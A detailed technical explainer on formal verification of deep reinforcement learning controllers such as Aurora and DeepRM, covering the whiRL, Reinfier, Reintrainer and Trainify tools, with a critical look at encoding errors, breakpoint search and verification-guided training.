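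The option to disregard inputs was useful for DeepRM, a controller that assigns jobs to a computing cluster. The original whiRL had found cases in which DeepRM tries to start a job when no processor or memory is free. Amir and colleagues let the amount of free capacity take any value and proved that, whenever the queue is full of identical jobs, the network ranks starting the second job above waiting. The earlier counterexamples were therefore not rare exceptions, since DeepRM never waits with such a queue, even when the cluster has no free capacity.

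### How the sliding history links decisions

whiRL treats the network's inputs as the state of the system. For Aurora, two successive states share nine of their ten observations. At each decision the oldest observation drops out, the others move along one place, and a new one comes in. whiRL adds this overlap to the query as a set of equations between neighbouring copies of the network.

Eight copies of Aurora have 240 inputs, but the equations for the overlap between states leave the verifier only 51 numbers to set independently, thirty for the first state and three for each of the seven later ones. The query remains hard because the eight copies still have 384 neurons between them.

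The overlap also makes it easier to look for endless failures. To refute a rule that something must eventually happen, whiRL searches for a loop of bad states. In a loop of two states, the observations must alternate between A and B, so six numbers describe the whole loop. If all ten observations are equal, shifting them leaves the state unchanged, so it can follow itself, as in the Custard query. A run can also stay bad for ever without repeating a state, and Eliyahu and colleagues note that bounded model checking cannot find such runs.

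whiRL has no detailed model of the internet, so the new observation can take a wide range of values. This makes a proof stronger, because it covers every way the network outside might respond, including some that never occur in practice. It makes a counterexample weaker, because the response it relies on may be one of those that never occur. Eliyahu and colleagues also let a run begin in any state, since a route may change or another sender may join at any time.

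### Four rules and three sets of verdicts

Eliyahu and colleagues wrote four rules for Aurora. All of them apply when the delay is steady and close to its minimum, with latency inflation within 0.01 of zero and a latency ratio of at most 1.01. A good network also has a send ratio of exactly 1. Heavy loss means a send ratio of at least 2. Loss can be heavy while the delay stays low if the links have small buffers, which drop packets instead of queueing them. The rules are:

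- **Never stuck:** on a good network, Aurora eventually changes its rate.
- **Eventual speed-up:** on a good network, it eventually raises its rate.
- **Immediate slow-down:** under heavy loss, it lowers its rate at the next decision.
- **Eventual slow-down:** if heavy loss continues, it eventually lowers its rate.

Immediate slow-down is a safety property and the others are liveness properties. Yang and colleagues later checked all four with Reinfier, their own verifier.

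| Rule | whiRL, bounded model checking | whiRL 2.0, k-induction | Reinfier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stuck | no counterexample up to k = 10 (seconds) | – | proven |
| Eventual speed-up | falsified at k = 2 (seconds) | proven at k = 2 (seconds) | falsified |
| Immediate slow-down | falsified at k = 1 (seconds) | – | falsified |
| Eventual slow-down | no counterexample up to k = 8 (hours) | proven at k = 5 (about 4.5 hours) | falsified |

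In whiRL's counterexample to eventual speed-up, Aurora keeps lowering its rate on an excellent network until it reaches the minimum, and stays there. Nothing in its observations would make it stop, because a sender that slows down still sees low delay and no loss, and the rate is not among its thirty inputs. Slowing down forever still satisfies the never-stuck rule, which forbids only an endless series of outputs that are exactly 0.

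The counterexample to immediate slow-down is a history of high and fluctuating loss after which Aurora leaves its rate unchanged. This might be harmless if Aurora reacted a moment later, which is why eventual slow-down matters. whiRL's queries about eventual slow-down took longer as copies were added. They took seconds up to k = 3, minutes from k = 4 to 6, and hours at k = 7 and 8. At k = 9 and 10 they had not finished after 24 hours, so longer loops remained possible.

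The k-induction result would settle the question with only five copies. It would show that, under heavy loss, Aurora never makes five decisions in a row without slowing down, whatever state it starts from. This is stronger than the bounded search result at k = 8, which ruled out only loops of bad states, because k-induction rules out any five bad states in a row, whether or not they form a loop. If the result holds, Aurora might still make up to four decisions in a row without slowing down.

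Eliyahu and colleagues also checked the rules during training, which lasted seven episodes. The network passed "never stuck" and "eventual slow-down" after the first episode but failed the other two throughout. They suspect that the reward function penalizes a few situations so heavily that the network quickly learns to avoid them and never learns the rest. In that case more training would not help, and an engineer would have to change the reward or override the network by hand.

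### One rule, both proven and falsified

Two analyses disagree on whether Aurora eventually speeds up. whiRL found a loop in which it never does, whereas Amir and colleagues report that it cannot make even two decisions in a row without speeding up. These results cannot both be true of the same network, because repeating the loop produces any number of consecutive decisions without speeding up.

A difference in training could explain this, but Amir and colleagues do not say that they used a different neural network, and they state that they proved the property as the earlier paper formulated it. They cite that paper for a counterexample under good network conditions, but they describe it as a violation of a one-step rule that the next decision should not lower the rate. They also don't seem to have confused eventual speed-up with the easier never-stuck rule, because the slides for their conference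 talk list the two separately. Reinfier's result matches that of the original whiRL.

### The encoding error

Reinfier's result on eventual slow-down contradicts that of both versions of whiRL. Yang and colleagues found the rule falsified and told the whiRL team. They report that the team confirmed a mistake in its papers, which they attribute to an incorrect encoding, meaning that the constraints given to the verifier did not express the intended rule.

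This explanation is plausible. Reinfier can also use Marabou, so a fault in the search is a less obvious cause. Reinfier also checked only send ratios from 2 to 100, while whiRL's rule has no upper limit, so whiRL should have been able to find any run that Reinfier found.

Yang and colleagues do not, however, say which constraint was wrong or quote the confirmation. They also have an interest in reporting the error, which they present as a reason to use DRLP, a compact language they designed for writing such rules.

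It is also unclear how badly Aurora breaks the rule. In whiRL, a counterexample to an "eventually" rule has to return to an earlier state. The formula that Yang and colleagues give for Reinfier instead requires a run of bad states with no repeats. Such a run shows that the controller fails k times in a row, but not that it fails forever. They report the verdict but not the value of k. If k was below 5, the counterexample would not conflict with the k-induction proof, and only the reported confirmation would show that the proof was wrong.

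Encoding errors are easy to make. For eventual slow-down at k = 5, the user has to set ranges for 150 inputs and link the five histories with 108 equations. One wrong index can exclude the runs in which the controller fails.

Encoding mistakes are also hard to notice when they lead to a proof. Suppose the engineer who tested the braking network wanted to check distances from 1 to 3 m but typed "d ≥ 3 and d ≤ 1". No distance satisfies both conditions, so the verifier finds no exception and returns "proven", as it would even for a network that never brakes. If the engineer had made the range too wide instead, the verifier might have returned a counterexample, and the engineer could have seen that it lay outside the intended range. A proof provides no such example to inspect. An easy safeguard is to run the query on a controller that plainly breaks the rule. If the verifier still returns "proven",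 the encoding is wrong.

Rules can also change between papers. The three papers on Verily and whiRL all report that DeepRM passes one test of whether it starts jobs when capacity is free. Kazak and colleagues tested a single large job with the whole cluster free. Eliyahu and colleagues define the rule that passed as five small jobs with half the capacity in use, but their result describes a single large job and a free cluster. Amir and colleagues describe the same result as a queue full of small jobs with the whole cluster free. A verifier may have answered each query correctly, but a reader cannot be sure which of these claims it proved.

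A proof therefore establishes that the controller follows the rule only if the constraints express the rule correctly. A concise language such as DRLP makes the constraints easier to read, but someone still has to check that they mean what the engineer intended. Reinfier's result shows why it is useful to have a second team write the constraints again from the rule's description in words.

### Searching for a limit that does hold

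Even a correct encoding contains constants that someone had to choose, and Eliyahu and colleagues call the ones in their rules somewhat arbitrary. They suggest that a tool might instead find invariants to work out the conditions under which a rule holds.

Amir and colleagues built a partly automatic version of this into whiRL 2.0. The user fixes most of the query and chooses one quantity to vary. The tool then runs the verifier repeatedly, halving the remaining range each time, until it finds the point where counterexamples stop. The resulting statements hold in every state, so they count as invariants without any proof that they carry over from one decision to the next.

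Aurora sometimes slows down on a good network, and one search finds a limit on how large that mistake can be. The tool starts with two outputs, 0 and a number too negative for Aurora to produce. It checks whether Aurora can produce an output at or below their midpoint. If so, the midpoint replaces the higher number; otherwise it replaces the lower one. The tool repeats this until the gap is small enough, then returns the lower number, which Aurora cannot reach. Aurora therefore never lowers its rate by that much or more on a good network. The search takes a few seconds because each query covers only one decision.

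Another search concerns Aurora's failure to slow down immediately under heavy loss. It fixes an upper limit M for the send ratio and looks for a lower limit L such that Aurora always slows down if all ten send ratios lie between L and M. In the slides for their talk, Amir and colleagues start with L = 2, where a counterexample exists, and then try the midpoint between 2 and M. If M were 66, six queries would narrow the range for L from 64 to 1. Halving the range works because raising L only removes inputs, so once the rule holds for one value of L, it holds for every higher value.

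To find out what these limits reveal about a controller, Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until they earned about the same reward as the original. The copies failed in different ways. Some failed to slow down only when the highest of the ten send ratios was at least twice the lowest. These controllers coped with steady loss, however heavy, but not with loss that fluctuated strongly. For others the size of the ratios mattered, so a controller might always slow down when all ten ratios were between 1 and some limit, but not when the limit was slightly higher.

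Average reward would not have distinguished these controllers. Amir and colleagues conclude that networks with the same reward in training can behave very differently on inputs outside the training data. They do not say how many copies they trained or how many fell into each group, so the result does not show how common such differences are.

The limits can also reveal a fault that the search did not target. A range of send ratios that starts at 1 includes a network with no loss. A controller that slows down everywhere in that range therefore slows down whenever the network is good, which also breaks the eventual speed-up rule.

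## Finding where the answer flips: breakpoint search on Aurora

Amir and colleagues left one number in a rule unspecified and halved its range until the counterexamples stopped. Reinfier extends this search to any number in a rule, and to several numbers at once. It then uses the results to explain what a controller does.

An earlier tool, UINT, uses a solver to answer questions about how a network makes decisions, such as which input matters most, or how little would have to change for the network to decide differently. It writes each question as a formula for the solver. Huang and colleagues presented UINT in 2023, in *Toward a Unified Framework for Verifying and Interpreting Learning-Based Networking Systems*, and Yang and colleagues credit it with being the first to treat several of these questions this way. Verifiers had already been used for explanation, though. In 2021, *Analyzing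 Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification* used one to help build an accurate picture of a controller, and to prove properties that had rested on educated guesses.

According to Yang and colleagues, UINT covers only robustness properties and needs a different method for each question. Reinfier uses breakpoint search for every question.

### Leaving a number open

Users write rules for Reinfier in DRLP (Deep Reinforcement Learning Property), a language based on Python. A script first gives values to variables, then lists the conditions P, and finally lists the expected results Q. In these scripts, x stands for the network's inputs, y for its outputs, and k for the verification depth, which is the number of successive decisions that one query covers.

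The PyPI page *Reinfier* explains a nine-line script for a controller with two inputs and one output. The first line gives the variable *a* the values 0 and 1. The script assumes that both inputs start at *a* and that every input stays between −1 and 1. It models the environment by letting each input stay the same or rise by up to 0.5 after a positive output, and stay the same or fall by up to 0.5 after any other output. The rule to check is that the output never drops below −2. The same script works for any *k*. Because *a* has two values, Reinfier checks two properties.

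Conditions on separate lines must all hold. For an "eventually" rule, the user puts the expected results in a block marked "orange", and at least one of them must hold.

Reinfier calls an existing verifier, such as Marabou, to search for counterexamples, and uses k-induction by default. It returns a verdict, the depth k at which it reached that verdict, and a counterexample if there is one.

A script becomes a template when one of its numbers has no value yet. For the braking network N from the first section, one template is

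d in [t, 3] implies N(d) ≥ 3

with t left open. A breakpoint is a value of the open number at which the verdict flips. This template has one, at t = 1. If t is below 1, the range includes distances at which the network brakes too weakly, and from 1 m upwards it does not. The network's formula has kinks at 2 m and 6 m, where its linear pieces meet, but these are not breakpoints. A breakpoint depends on the rule as well as the network. If the required force were 2.5 instead of 3, the breakpoint would be at half a metre.

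### The search step by step

The search starts with a list of open numbers, each with a lower limit, an upper limit and a precision. The main algorithm that Yang and colleagues give works as follows:

1. Step through all the open numbers except the last, from the lower limit upwards, in steps as large as the precision. Carry out the remaining steps for each combination of values.
2. Run the verifier with the last number at its lower limit, and again with it at its upper limit.
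3. If the two verdicts differ, run the verifier at the midpoint.
4. If the midpoint is falsified, replace it with the value found in the counterexample.
5. Let this value replace whichever end has the same verdict.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the two ends are closer together than the precision, then record a breakpoint.

In the braking template, for example, t lies between 0 and 3. The verifier falsifies the rule at t = 0 and proves it at t = 3. It also proves the rule at the midpoint, 1.5, which becomes the new upper end. At 0.75 it falsifies the rule and returns a counterexample, say d = 0.9. The lower end can then move to 0.9, because every range that starts at or below 0.9 m contains that counterexample. The next midpoint is 1.2.

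Each value tried takes at least one call to the verifier, so whether a search is practical depends on how many values it tries. Suppose t runs from 1 to 100 with a precision of 0.01. Halving takes 16 calls, two for the ends and 14 for the midpoints, because 14 halvings are the fewest that shrink the gap of 99 below 0.01. It can take fewer if counterexamples allow larger jumps. A linear search that tries every value takes 9,901 calls. At one second per call, halving takes 16 seconds and the linear search takes two and three-quarter hours.

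Each further open number multiplies the calls needed. Stepping a second number through 100 values turns 16 calls into 1,600, and doing the same with a third makes it 160,000. Yang and colleagues' usage example is much coarser. It moves one number from −0.7 to −0.3 in steps of 0.02 and repeatedly halves the range of another, initially 1 to 20, to a precision of 0.1, which takes about 200 calls.

Halving only works if the two ends have different verdicts. If the verdicts match, the loop never starts, even though the verdict may flip twice in between. The printed algorithm still records a breakpoint, because the line that does so comes after the loop and is unconditional. It is unclear which value it would record, since the algorithm has not tried any midpoint.

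A more general version in the paper's appendix records a value as a breakpoint only when its verdict differs from that of the value tested before it. This works for a linear search, where consecutive values are neighbours, but when the search halves the range, consecutive values can lie far apart on either side of the flip. In the braking example, the verdicts at 1.5, 0.75 and 1.2 are proven, falsified and proven, so this version would record breakpoints at 0.75 and 1.2, although the only real one is at 1. The usage example passes the results through another function, which may remove such false breakpoints.

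Neither version correctly handles a query that the verifier cannot decide. In the main algorithm, an undecided midpoint matches neither end, so neither end moves and the search repeats the same query forever. The breakpoints reported below for the send ratio, the output and the latency ratio came from linear searches, so faults in the binary search do not affect them.

### Five questions for one search

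Yang and colleagues use breakpoints to answer five kinds of question about a controller. The table shows each one for the braking network. The last three start from a distance of 2.5 m, where the force is 3.5.

| Explanation | Question | Template | Breakpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision boundary | Under which conditions does the rule hold? | d in [t, 3] implies force ≥ f | f = 2 + t up to t = 1, then f = 3 |
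| Intuitiveness | Does the verdict flip at most once? | d in [t, 3] implies force ≥ 3 | one, at t = 1 |
| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change that leads to a different decision? | d within e of 2.5 m implies force ≥ 3 | e = 0.5 |
| Sensitivity | How far can the output move if an input moves by 0.2? | d within 0.2 m of 2.5 m implies force within s of 3.5 | s = 0.2 |
| Importance | How little must an input move to change the output by 0.1? | d within e of 2.5 m implies force within 0.1 of 3.5 | e = 0.1 |

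A counterfactual search can change all the inputs at once, whereas sensitivity and importance concern one input at a time, or a chosen group, while the others stay fixed.

A decision boundary needs two open numbers. The search steps through values of t, finds the breakpoint of f for each, and fits a curve to the points. Between the points, the curve is an estimate. In the braking template, though, a proof at one point also proves weaker claims. If the force is at least 2.5 between 0.5 and 3 m, it is also at least 2.4 between 0.6 and 3 m.

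For Aurora, Yang and colleagues draw four such maps, with a green area where the rule holds and a red area where it does not. One map, for immediate slow-down, varies the lower limits on latency inflation and latency ratio. Another, for speeding up when no packets are lost, varies their exact values. Proving a point on that second map does not show whether the rule holds at neighbouring points, so the map's boundary depends more heavily on the fitted curve.

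The formulas for counterfactuals and importance cannot work as printed. The counterfactual formula requires every input within e of the original to produce the new target output. The original input is always within e of itself and does not produce the target, so the verifier would return "falsified" for every e and the search would find no breakpoint. The importance formula has the same fault. The queries in the table above instead test when the old behaviour stops being guaranteed. For counterfactuals, the list of experiments has "exist" where the formula has "for all", so the error is probably only in the printed formula.

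### What the number 50.11 guarantees

The main Aurora result concerns immediate slow-down, the rule about heavy loss that Aurora broke. Yang and colleagues replaced the threshold that Eliyahu and colleagues had set for heavy loss, a send ratio of 2, with an open number t:

all ten send ratios in [t, 100] implies output < 0

The verdict changes from falsified to proven at t = 50.11. At that send ratio, about one packet in fifty arrives, so 98 per cent are lost, and at a ratio of 100 the loss is 99 per cent. The search therefore guarantees that Aurora slows down if the delay is steady and minimal and packet loss was between 98 and 99 per cent in each of the last ten observations. A connection that loses this many packets is almost unusable, so the guarantee has little practical value.

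A single failing history is enough to falsify a rule, so Aurora may still slow down after many histories with a loss of 60 or 80 per cent. The 98 per cent breakpoint marks where the guarantee starts and doesn't show how often Aurora fails below it.

The reported breakpoint may also depend on the chosen upper limit of 100. Some of the copies of Aurora that Amir and colleagues trained failed only when the highest send ratio was at least twice the lowest. For such a controller, the answer to the template above would flip at a lower limit of about 50, because a range from 50 to 100 still allows one ratio to be double another and a range that starts any higher does not. The reported value of 50.11 is very close to that, with a ratio of 100/50.11 = 1.996.

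This could be a coincidence, but the structure of the network gives a reason to expect it. The constants in a ReLU network matter less as its inputs grow. When the send ratios are large and the other inputs are nearly fixed, doubling all ten ratios roughly doubles the output and leaves its sign unchanged. Whether Aurora slows down then depends more on the pattern of the ratios than on their size. If this explains the result, raising the upper limit to 200 would move the breakpoint to about 100, and 50.11 reflects Aurora's response to fluctuating loss rather than a threshold for heavy loss. Rerunning the search with that limit would show whether the breakpoint moves.

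A second search shows how large the mistake can be. It again uses send ratios between 2 and 100, and looks for the values of v for which the output is always below v. The breakpoint is 86, so after some history of steady, minimal delay and heavy loss, Aurora speeds up with an output close to 86. Yang and colleagues report outputs of −1.119 and 7.275 for two other inputs, so 86 is a very strong push in the wrong direction. A result of "falsified" alone would not have shown this, because an output of 0 also breaks the rule.

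A third search varies the lower limit, v, on the latency ratio and reports a breakpoint at 98.07. The range printed for it, [v, 1.01], cannot be right. It is empty for any v above 1.01, so the verifier would have no inputs to check and would return "proven", which would put the breakpoint at about 1.01. The team probably searched [v, 100]. In that case, Aurora is certain to slow down under every pattern of heavy loss only when the average delay is at least 98 times the shortest delay so far. The result shows only where this guarantee starts. Aurora may well slow down after many histories with lower ratios, so the result does not support Yang and colleagues' reading that Aurora slows down only when the ratio is very high.

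The search on eventual slow-down also gives 50.11. Because this equals the breakpoint for immediate slow-down, the comparison doesn't show that the safety rule is stricter, although Yang and colleagues comment that it does. The safety rule must be at least as strict, since a controller that slows down at every decision also slows down at some decision. The breakpoint for eventual slow-down could therefore have been lower than 50.11, and it is worth asking why it was not.

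Reinfier may have stopped at depth 1. With only one decision to check, "at every decision" and "at some decision" mean the same thing, so the second search would have repeated the first. The other possibility, which is much worse for Aurora, is that whenever t is even slightly below 50.11, there is a run of several decisions in which Aurora never slows down. The depth of the counterexamples would show which explanation is right, but the paper does not give it here either.

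### A test that every controller passes

Yang and colleagues present these four searches as an intuitiveness examination. The two slow-down searches on the send ratio are based on the intuition that Aurora should be more likely to slow down as more packets go missing. A controller passes if the search finds at most one breakpoint. Each of the four searches found exactly one, and the team concludes that Aurora passes.

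It could not have failed. Yang and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from a theorem in the same paper. The theorem concerns relaxations, which are weaker versions of a property:

if P′ is contained in P, and Q is contained in Q′, then "P implies Q" guarantees "P′ implies Q′"

This follows because any input in P′ is also in P, so its output is in Q and therefore in Q′. If a rule holds, it also holds when it covers fewer inputs or accepts more outputs.

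A template is nested if raising the open number only ever relaxes the property or only ever tightens it. Such a template has at most one breakpoint, whatever the network computes. If raising the number relaxes the property, a property proven at one value also holds at every higher value, so the verdict can change from falsified to proven but never back. If raising the number tightens the property, the verdict can only change from proven to falsified.

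All four Aurora templates are nested. Three of them raise the lower limit of an input range, which removes inputs, and the fourth raises the upper limit on the output, which allows more outputs. A network with random weights would pass all four tests.

A controller that does the opposite of what the test is meant to check would also pass, because it could have no breakpoints. Suppose its output is the latest send ratio minus 60, so it slows down when loss is moderate and speeds up when nearly everything is lost. Every range [t, 100] includes a ratio of 100, where the output is 40, so the verifier returns "falsified" for every t.

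Finding two flips in a nested template would reveal a fault in the verifier or in the encoding of the rule, so counting flips is somewhat useful for checking the tools, but it requires a linear search. Binary search is enough to find the breakpoint alone, because a nested template has no second flip to miss. At a precision of 0.01, it takes 16 verifier calls instead of 9,901.

The braking network shows what the test overlooks. It brakes more weakly at half a metre than at 2 m, which is surely unintuitive, yet "d in [t, 3] implies N(d) ≥ 3" flips once, at t = 1. A different template exposes the fault:

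d = t implies N(d) ≥ 3

This one is not nested, because raising t replaces one input with another. As t goes from 0 to 5 m, the property is falsified below 1 m, proven from 1 to 3 m, and falsified again above 3 m. The flip at 3 m is harmless, since the car needs less braking when the obstacle is far away. The flip at 1 m shows that the network brakes too weakly when the car is close to the obstacle.

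Binary search would miss both flips. The force is 2 at a distance of 0 m and 1 at 5 m, so the property is falsified at both ends of the range and the search stops before trying a midpoint. Templates that can test a controller's intuitiveness therefore need the slower linear search.

Testing single points also gives up the main advantage of a verifier. With one input, "d = t" only requires running the network once, and faults between the tested points stay hidden. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, object that rules built around fixed input states offer limited coverage. A sliding window avoids the gaps:

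d in [t, t + 0.5] implies N(d) ≥ 3

Ten such windows cover every distance from 0 to 5 m. The first two are falsified, the next four are proven, and the last four are falsified. For Aurora, a window could keep all ten send ratios between t and t + 1, which would also separate steady loss from fluctuating loss. If Aurora slowed down in every window from 2 to 100, its failures under heavy loss would have to involve fluctuation.

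Even a window only checks whether the output is negative, while the intuition is that more loss should never lead to a higher sending rate, all else being equal. Zangooei and colleagues test this kind of comparative rule directly by comparing related runs of the same controller.

### How far to a different decision

The counterfactual searches on Aurora vary three numbers, one for each kind of measurement. Each number applies to all ten observations of that kind. The distance in the last column is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

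| Question | Latency inflation | Latency ratio | Send ratio | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far must the lower limits rise before Aurora always slows down? | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 1.130 |
| How far must the ranges widen before Aurora can get stuck? | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.199 |
| Which change turns an output of −1.119 positive? | 2.20 | 1.20 | 0.16 | 2.511 |
| Which change turns an output of 7.275 negative? | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.348 |

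UINT could handle the last two questions and found practically the same changes, which is useful confirmation because UINT uses a different method. It could not express the first two questions, which are about rules rather than a single input.

The first row contains a more useful guarantee than the one starting at 50.11. The search starts from lower limits of 0, 1 and 2 for the three measurements, with upper limits of 100. Raising the lower limits only removes inputs, so the result should flip from falsified to proven. If so, Aurora always slows down when latency inflation is at least 0.60, the latency ratio at least 1.40 and the send ratio at least 2.87. A send ratio of 2.87 means that 65 per cent of packets are lost. When the delay is steady and minimal, the guarantee starts only at 98 per cent loss, so rising delay evidently makes a large difference to how Aurora responds to loss.

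The second row starts from the never-stuck rule. Aurora satisfies it, so the search widens the definition of a good network until the output can be approximately zero. The widened ranges extend up to a send ratio of 1.17, which corresponds to a loss of about 15 per cent, but also down to a send ratio of 0.83 and a latency ratio of 0.90. Both ratios are always at least 1 in practice, so if the counterexample has a ratio below 1, it cannot occur on a real connection.

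The other two rows also have problems. For the output of −1.119, the paper gives the original measurements as 2, 2 and 10, but the ranges it lists are centred on 0, 1 and 1. The first set describes a network with rising delay and 90 per cent loss, and the second describes a perfect network. If −1.119 belongs to the perfect network, Aurora was wrong to slow down, and the distance of 2.511 is how far conditions have to change before it speeds up. If it belongs to the bad network, slowing down was right, and the same distance is a safety margin. The output of 7.275 comes from a latency ratio of 0.5, which again cannot occur.

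The four distances should not be compared with one another either. Those in the first two rows measure how far the limits of a rule move, while those in the last two measure how far the measurements themselves move. All four also weight a change of 0.1 equally in latency inflation, latency ratio and send ratio, although such a change can be large for one measurement and small for another.

### Which measurement matters most

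Yang and colleagues tested importance and sensitivity at four inputs, each with a latency inflation of 0, a latency ratio of 1 or 2, and a send ratio of 1 or 2. To measure importance, they looked for the smallest change in each measurement that moves the output by 1, 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001. To measure sensitivity, they changed each measurement by up to those same amounts and looked for the largest effect on the output.

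Latency inflation needed a much smaller change than the latency ratio or the send ratio to move the output, and a change of a given size in it moved the output furthest. The order of the other two by importance depended on the input. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small change away from zero inflation signals that a stable network is becoming unstable, so Aurora adjusts its rate sharply.

They also describe the sensitivity result as reaffirming the importance result. For small changes, this agreement is almost inevitable because a ReLU network is linear around almost every input. If the output moves by g for each unit of a measurement, changing the measurement by ε moves the output by g·ε, and moving the output by δ requires changing the measurement by δ/g. The measurement with the largest g therefore comes first in both rankings, so the two results amount to one piece of evidence.

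The robustness checks in the same paper offer some separate support. Around an input with a latency inflation of 2, Reinfier proved that changing the latency ratio and the send ratio by up to 0.01 moves the output by no more than 0.05. Around an input with a latency inflation of −0.7, it found that the same bound fails for changes of up to 0.01 in latency inflation and latency ratio. Only the second check let latency inflation vary. The comparison is imperfect because the checks start from different inputs, and the second input is again the impossible one with a latency ratio of 0.5.

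Robustness is not always desirable, however. Reinfier also checked whether the output stays within 1 of its original value when the send ratio rises from 1 to as much as 21, and found that it does not always do so. A send ratio of 21 means that 95 per cent of packets are lost, and a controller whose output hardly changed in response would be a bad one.

The ranking also depends on the units. A change of 0.1 in latency inflation is ten times what the rules for Aurora allow for a steady delay. The same change in the send ratio, from 1 to 1.1, means a loss of 9 per cent, far below the rules' threshold for heavy loss. A fairer comparison would change each measurement by an amount typical of real traffic, and latency inflation might then lead by less, or not at all.

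## Six control tasks: using breakpoints to train a controller

Engineers usually train a controller first and verify it afterwards. If the check fails, they have to train again with little idea of what to change. Verification-in-the-loop training runs the verifier periodically during training and uses the results to guide the next round. Breakpoints help because they show how far a controller is from satisfying a rule. Yang and colleagues built them into a training method called Reintrainer and compared it with Trainify, an earlier tool that learns from counterexamples alone.

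### Trainify: one action per box of states

COOL-MC can't handle toy Pong because the game's states are real numbers, and no tool can list them all. *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem by dividing the states into a finite number of boxes. In mountain car, where a state is a position and a velocity, one box might contain all states with positions from 0 to 0.2 and velocities from 0 to 0.02. The network receives the endpoints of each interval instead of the exact state, so it takes the same action everywhere in the box.

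Trainify then repeats three steps:

1. Train the network on the boxes with an ordinary learning algorithm.
2. Build a graph of the boxes and run a model checker on it. Each box has an arrow to every box that the network's action might lead to.
3. If the rule fails, cut the boxes where it fails in half and return to step 1.

Trainify draws the arrows by computing bounds on the next state. In mountain car, if the position is p, the velocity is v and the action is a, the next position is p + v and the next velocity is v + a − 0.0025·cos(3p). If a is 0.001 in the box above, the next position lies between 0 and 0.22 and the next velocity between −0.0015 and 0.0189. Jin and colleagues print −0.0035 to 0.0165 for the velocity, which leaves out some states the car can reach. The slip may be only in the example, but if the tool used bounds that were too narrow, its proofs would be unsound.

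Correct bounds can still be too wide, so the graph may contain arrows that no real car would follow. A proof remains valid, but some counterexamples are false. Trainify cuts every failing box without checking whether the counterexample is real, which adds rounds of training. It cuts only along the variables that appear in the rule, because halving all n variables would replace each box with 2ⁿ smaller ones.

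As with COOL-MC, the size of the network hardly affects how long a check takes, but the number of boxes does. Each check took about 54 minutes for cart-pole and about a second for a pendulum.

Jin and colleagues tested sixteen combinations of network and rule across six tasks, and Trainify proved the rule in all sixteen. They checked ordinary controllers with a different verifier, Verisig 2.0, which proved the rule in eight. Verisig did not support six of the other queries and could not decide the remaining two, so the lack of a proof does not show that those eight controllers are unsafe. Simulations did find violations in three of them. Rewards were about the same for both kinds of training.

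### From a breakpoint to a penalty

Reintrainer trains the network for a while, runs the verifier, and measures how far the network is from satisfying each rule. It then adjusts the reward accordingly and resumes training. It stops when the network has converged and the verifier has proven that it satisfies every rule. Unlike Trainify, Reintrainer works with an ordinary network.

The main measurement is the gap between the number in the rule and the breakpoint:

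gap = |required value − breakpoint|

In Yang and colleagues' example of an output that should stay above 0, the breakpoint rises from −5 to −2 during training, so its gap from 0 falls from 5 to 2. Reintrainer finds the breakpoint by trying weaker thresholds between −10 and 0. If it finds none there, it extends the search to −40. Because the search is slow, Reintrainer varies only one number. By default, this is the lower limit of the action or, when the actions are discrete, the lower limit of the first input.

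A second measurement compares individual violations. The rule for mountain car says that the car must not accelerate left when its position is between −0.60 and −0.40 and its velocity is between 0.03 and 0.07. Each input gets a score that rises from 0 at the edge of its range to 1 at the middle, so a position of −0.50 scores 1 and −0.41 scores 0.1. Velocity works differently because 0.07 is the car's top speed, and the car can leave the range only by slowing down. Its score therefore rises all the way from 0 at 0.03 to 1 at 0.07. The scores combine into a distance:

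distance = √(Σ ρⱼ · scoreⱼ²) / Σ ρⱼ

The weight ρⱼ is the sensitivity of the network's output to input j, measured by moving that input slightly inwards from the edge of its range. The weights also shift the middle towards the more sensitive edge. With every weight set to 1 and a velocity of 0.05, accelerating left counts as 0.56 at a position of −0.50 and as 0.25 at −0.41.

Yang and colleagues reason that a car at −0.41 needs only a small change of position for the rule to stop applying. But the verifier checks every state in the box, including the corner at (−0.40, 0.03), where the distance is 0. The penalty is therefore weakest at states where a single wrong action still falsifies the rule.

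In the experiment that tested the gap, Reintrainer multiplied the distance by

1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

This factor is 0.99 for a gap of 5, 0.88 for a gap of 2, and 0.5 for a gap of 0. Narrowing the gap from 5 to 2 therefore lowers the penalty by only 11 per cent, and the factor is almost the same for a gap of 50 as for a gap of 5.

For rules that cover several decisions, Reintrainer also adjusts the rewards of the earlier steps that led to a violation. If the verifier falsifies a rule that the controller seldom breaks in training, Reintrainer adds counterexamples to the training data.

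### Which controllers passed

Yang and colleagues used the same six tasks as Jin and colleagues. B1 and B2 are small nonlinear systems that have to reach a target region. Tora is a cart on a spring, and a rotating arm inside the cart has to bring the system to rest.

| Task | Rule | Neurons in hidden layers | Reintrainer | Trainify | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | when moving right fast at the bottom, do not accelerate left | 256, 256 | proven | falsified | falsified |
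| Cart-pole | near the left edge, moving right with the pole tilting far right, push right | 256, 256 | proven | falsified | falsified |
| Pendulum | when slow and nearly upright, use a torque of at most 1 | 300, 400 | proven | proven | proven |
| B1 | eventually reach the target | 20, 20 | proven | proven | proven |
| B2 | eventually reach the target | 20, 20 | proven | proven | proven |
| Tora | always stay in the safe region | 3 × 100 and 3 × 200 | proven | falsified | falsified |

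Ordinary training passed three of the six tasks, so the evidence for Reintrainer comes from the other three: mountain car, cart-pole and Tora. The comparison on those tasks favours Reintrainer because it keeps training until the verifier proves the rule, whereas the ordinary controllers got only one check, at the end. An engineer could also train several ordinary controllers and keep one that passes. On mountain car, one ordinary run took 197 seconds and Reintrainer took 878, which is enough time for four ordinary runs, not counting the checks. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that used a verifier to select the best policy, but they did not include that approach in the comparison.

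The rules for the first three tasks each cover one decision in a small box of states. The box for mountain car contains about 3 per cent of the possible combinations of position and velocity. A controller that always accelerated right would satisfy the rule but never rock the car out of the valley. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) stresses that a controller's correctness depends on its interaction with its surroundings over time. Only the rules for B1, B2 and Tora concern that interaction. Jin and colleagues had also set harder rules for the other tasks, such as requiring that the car always reach the top of the hill.

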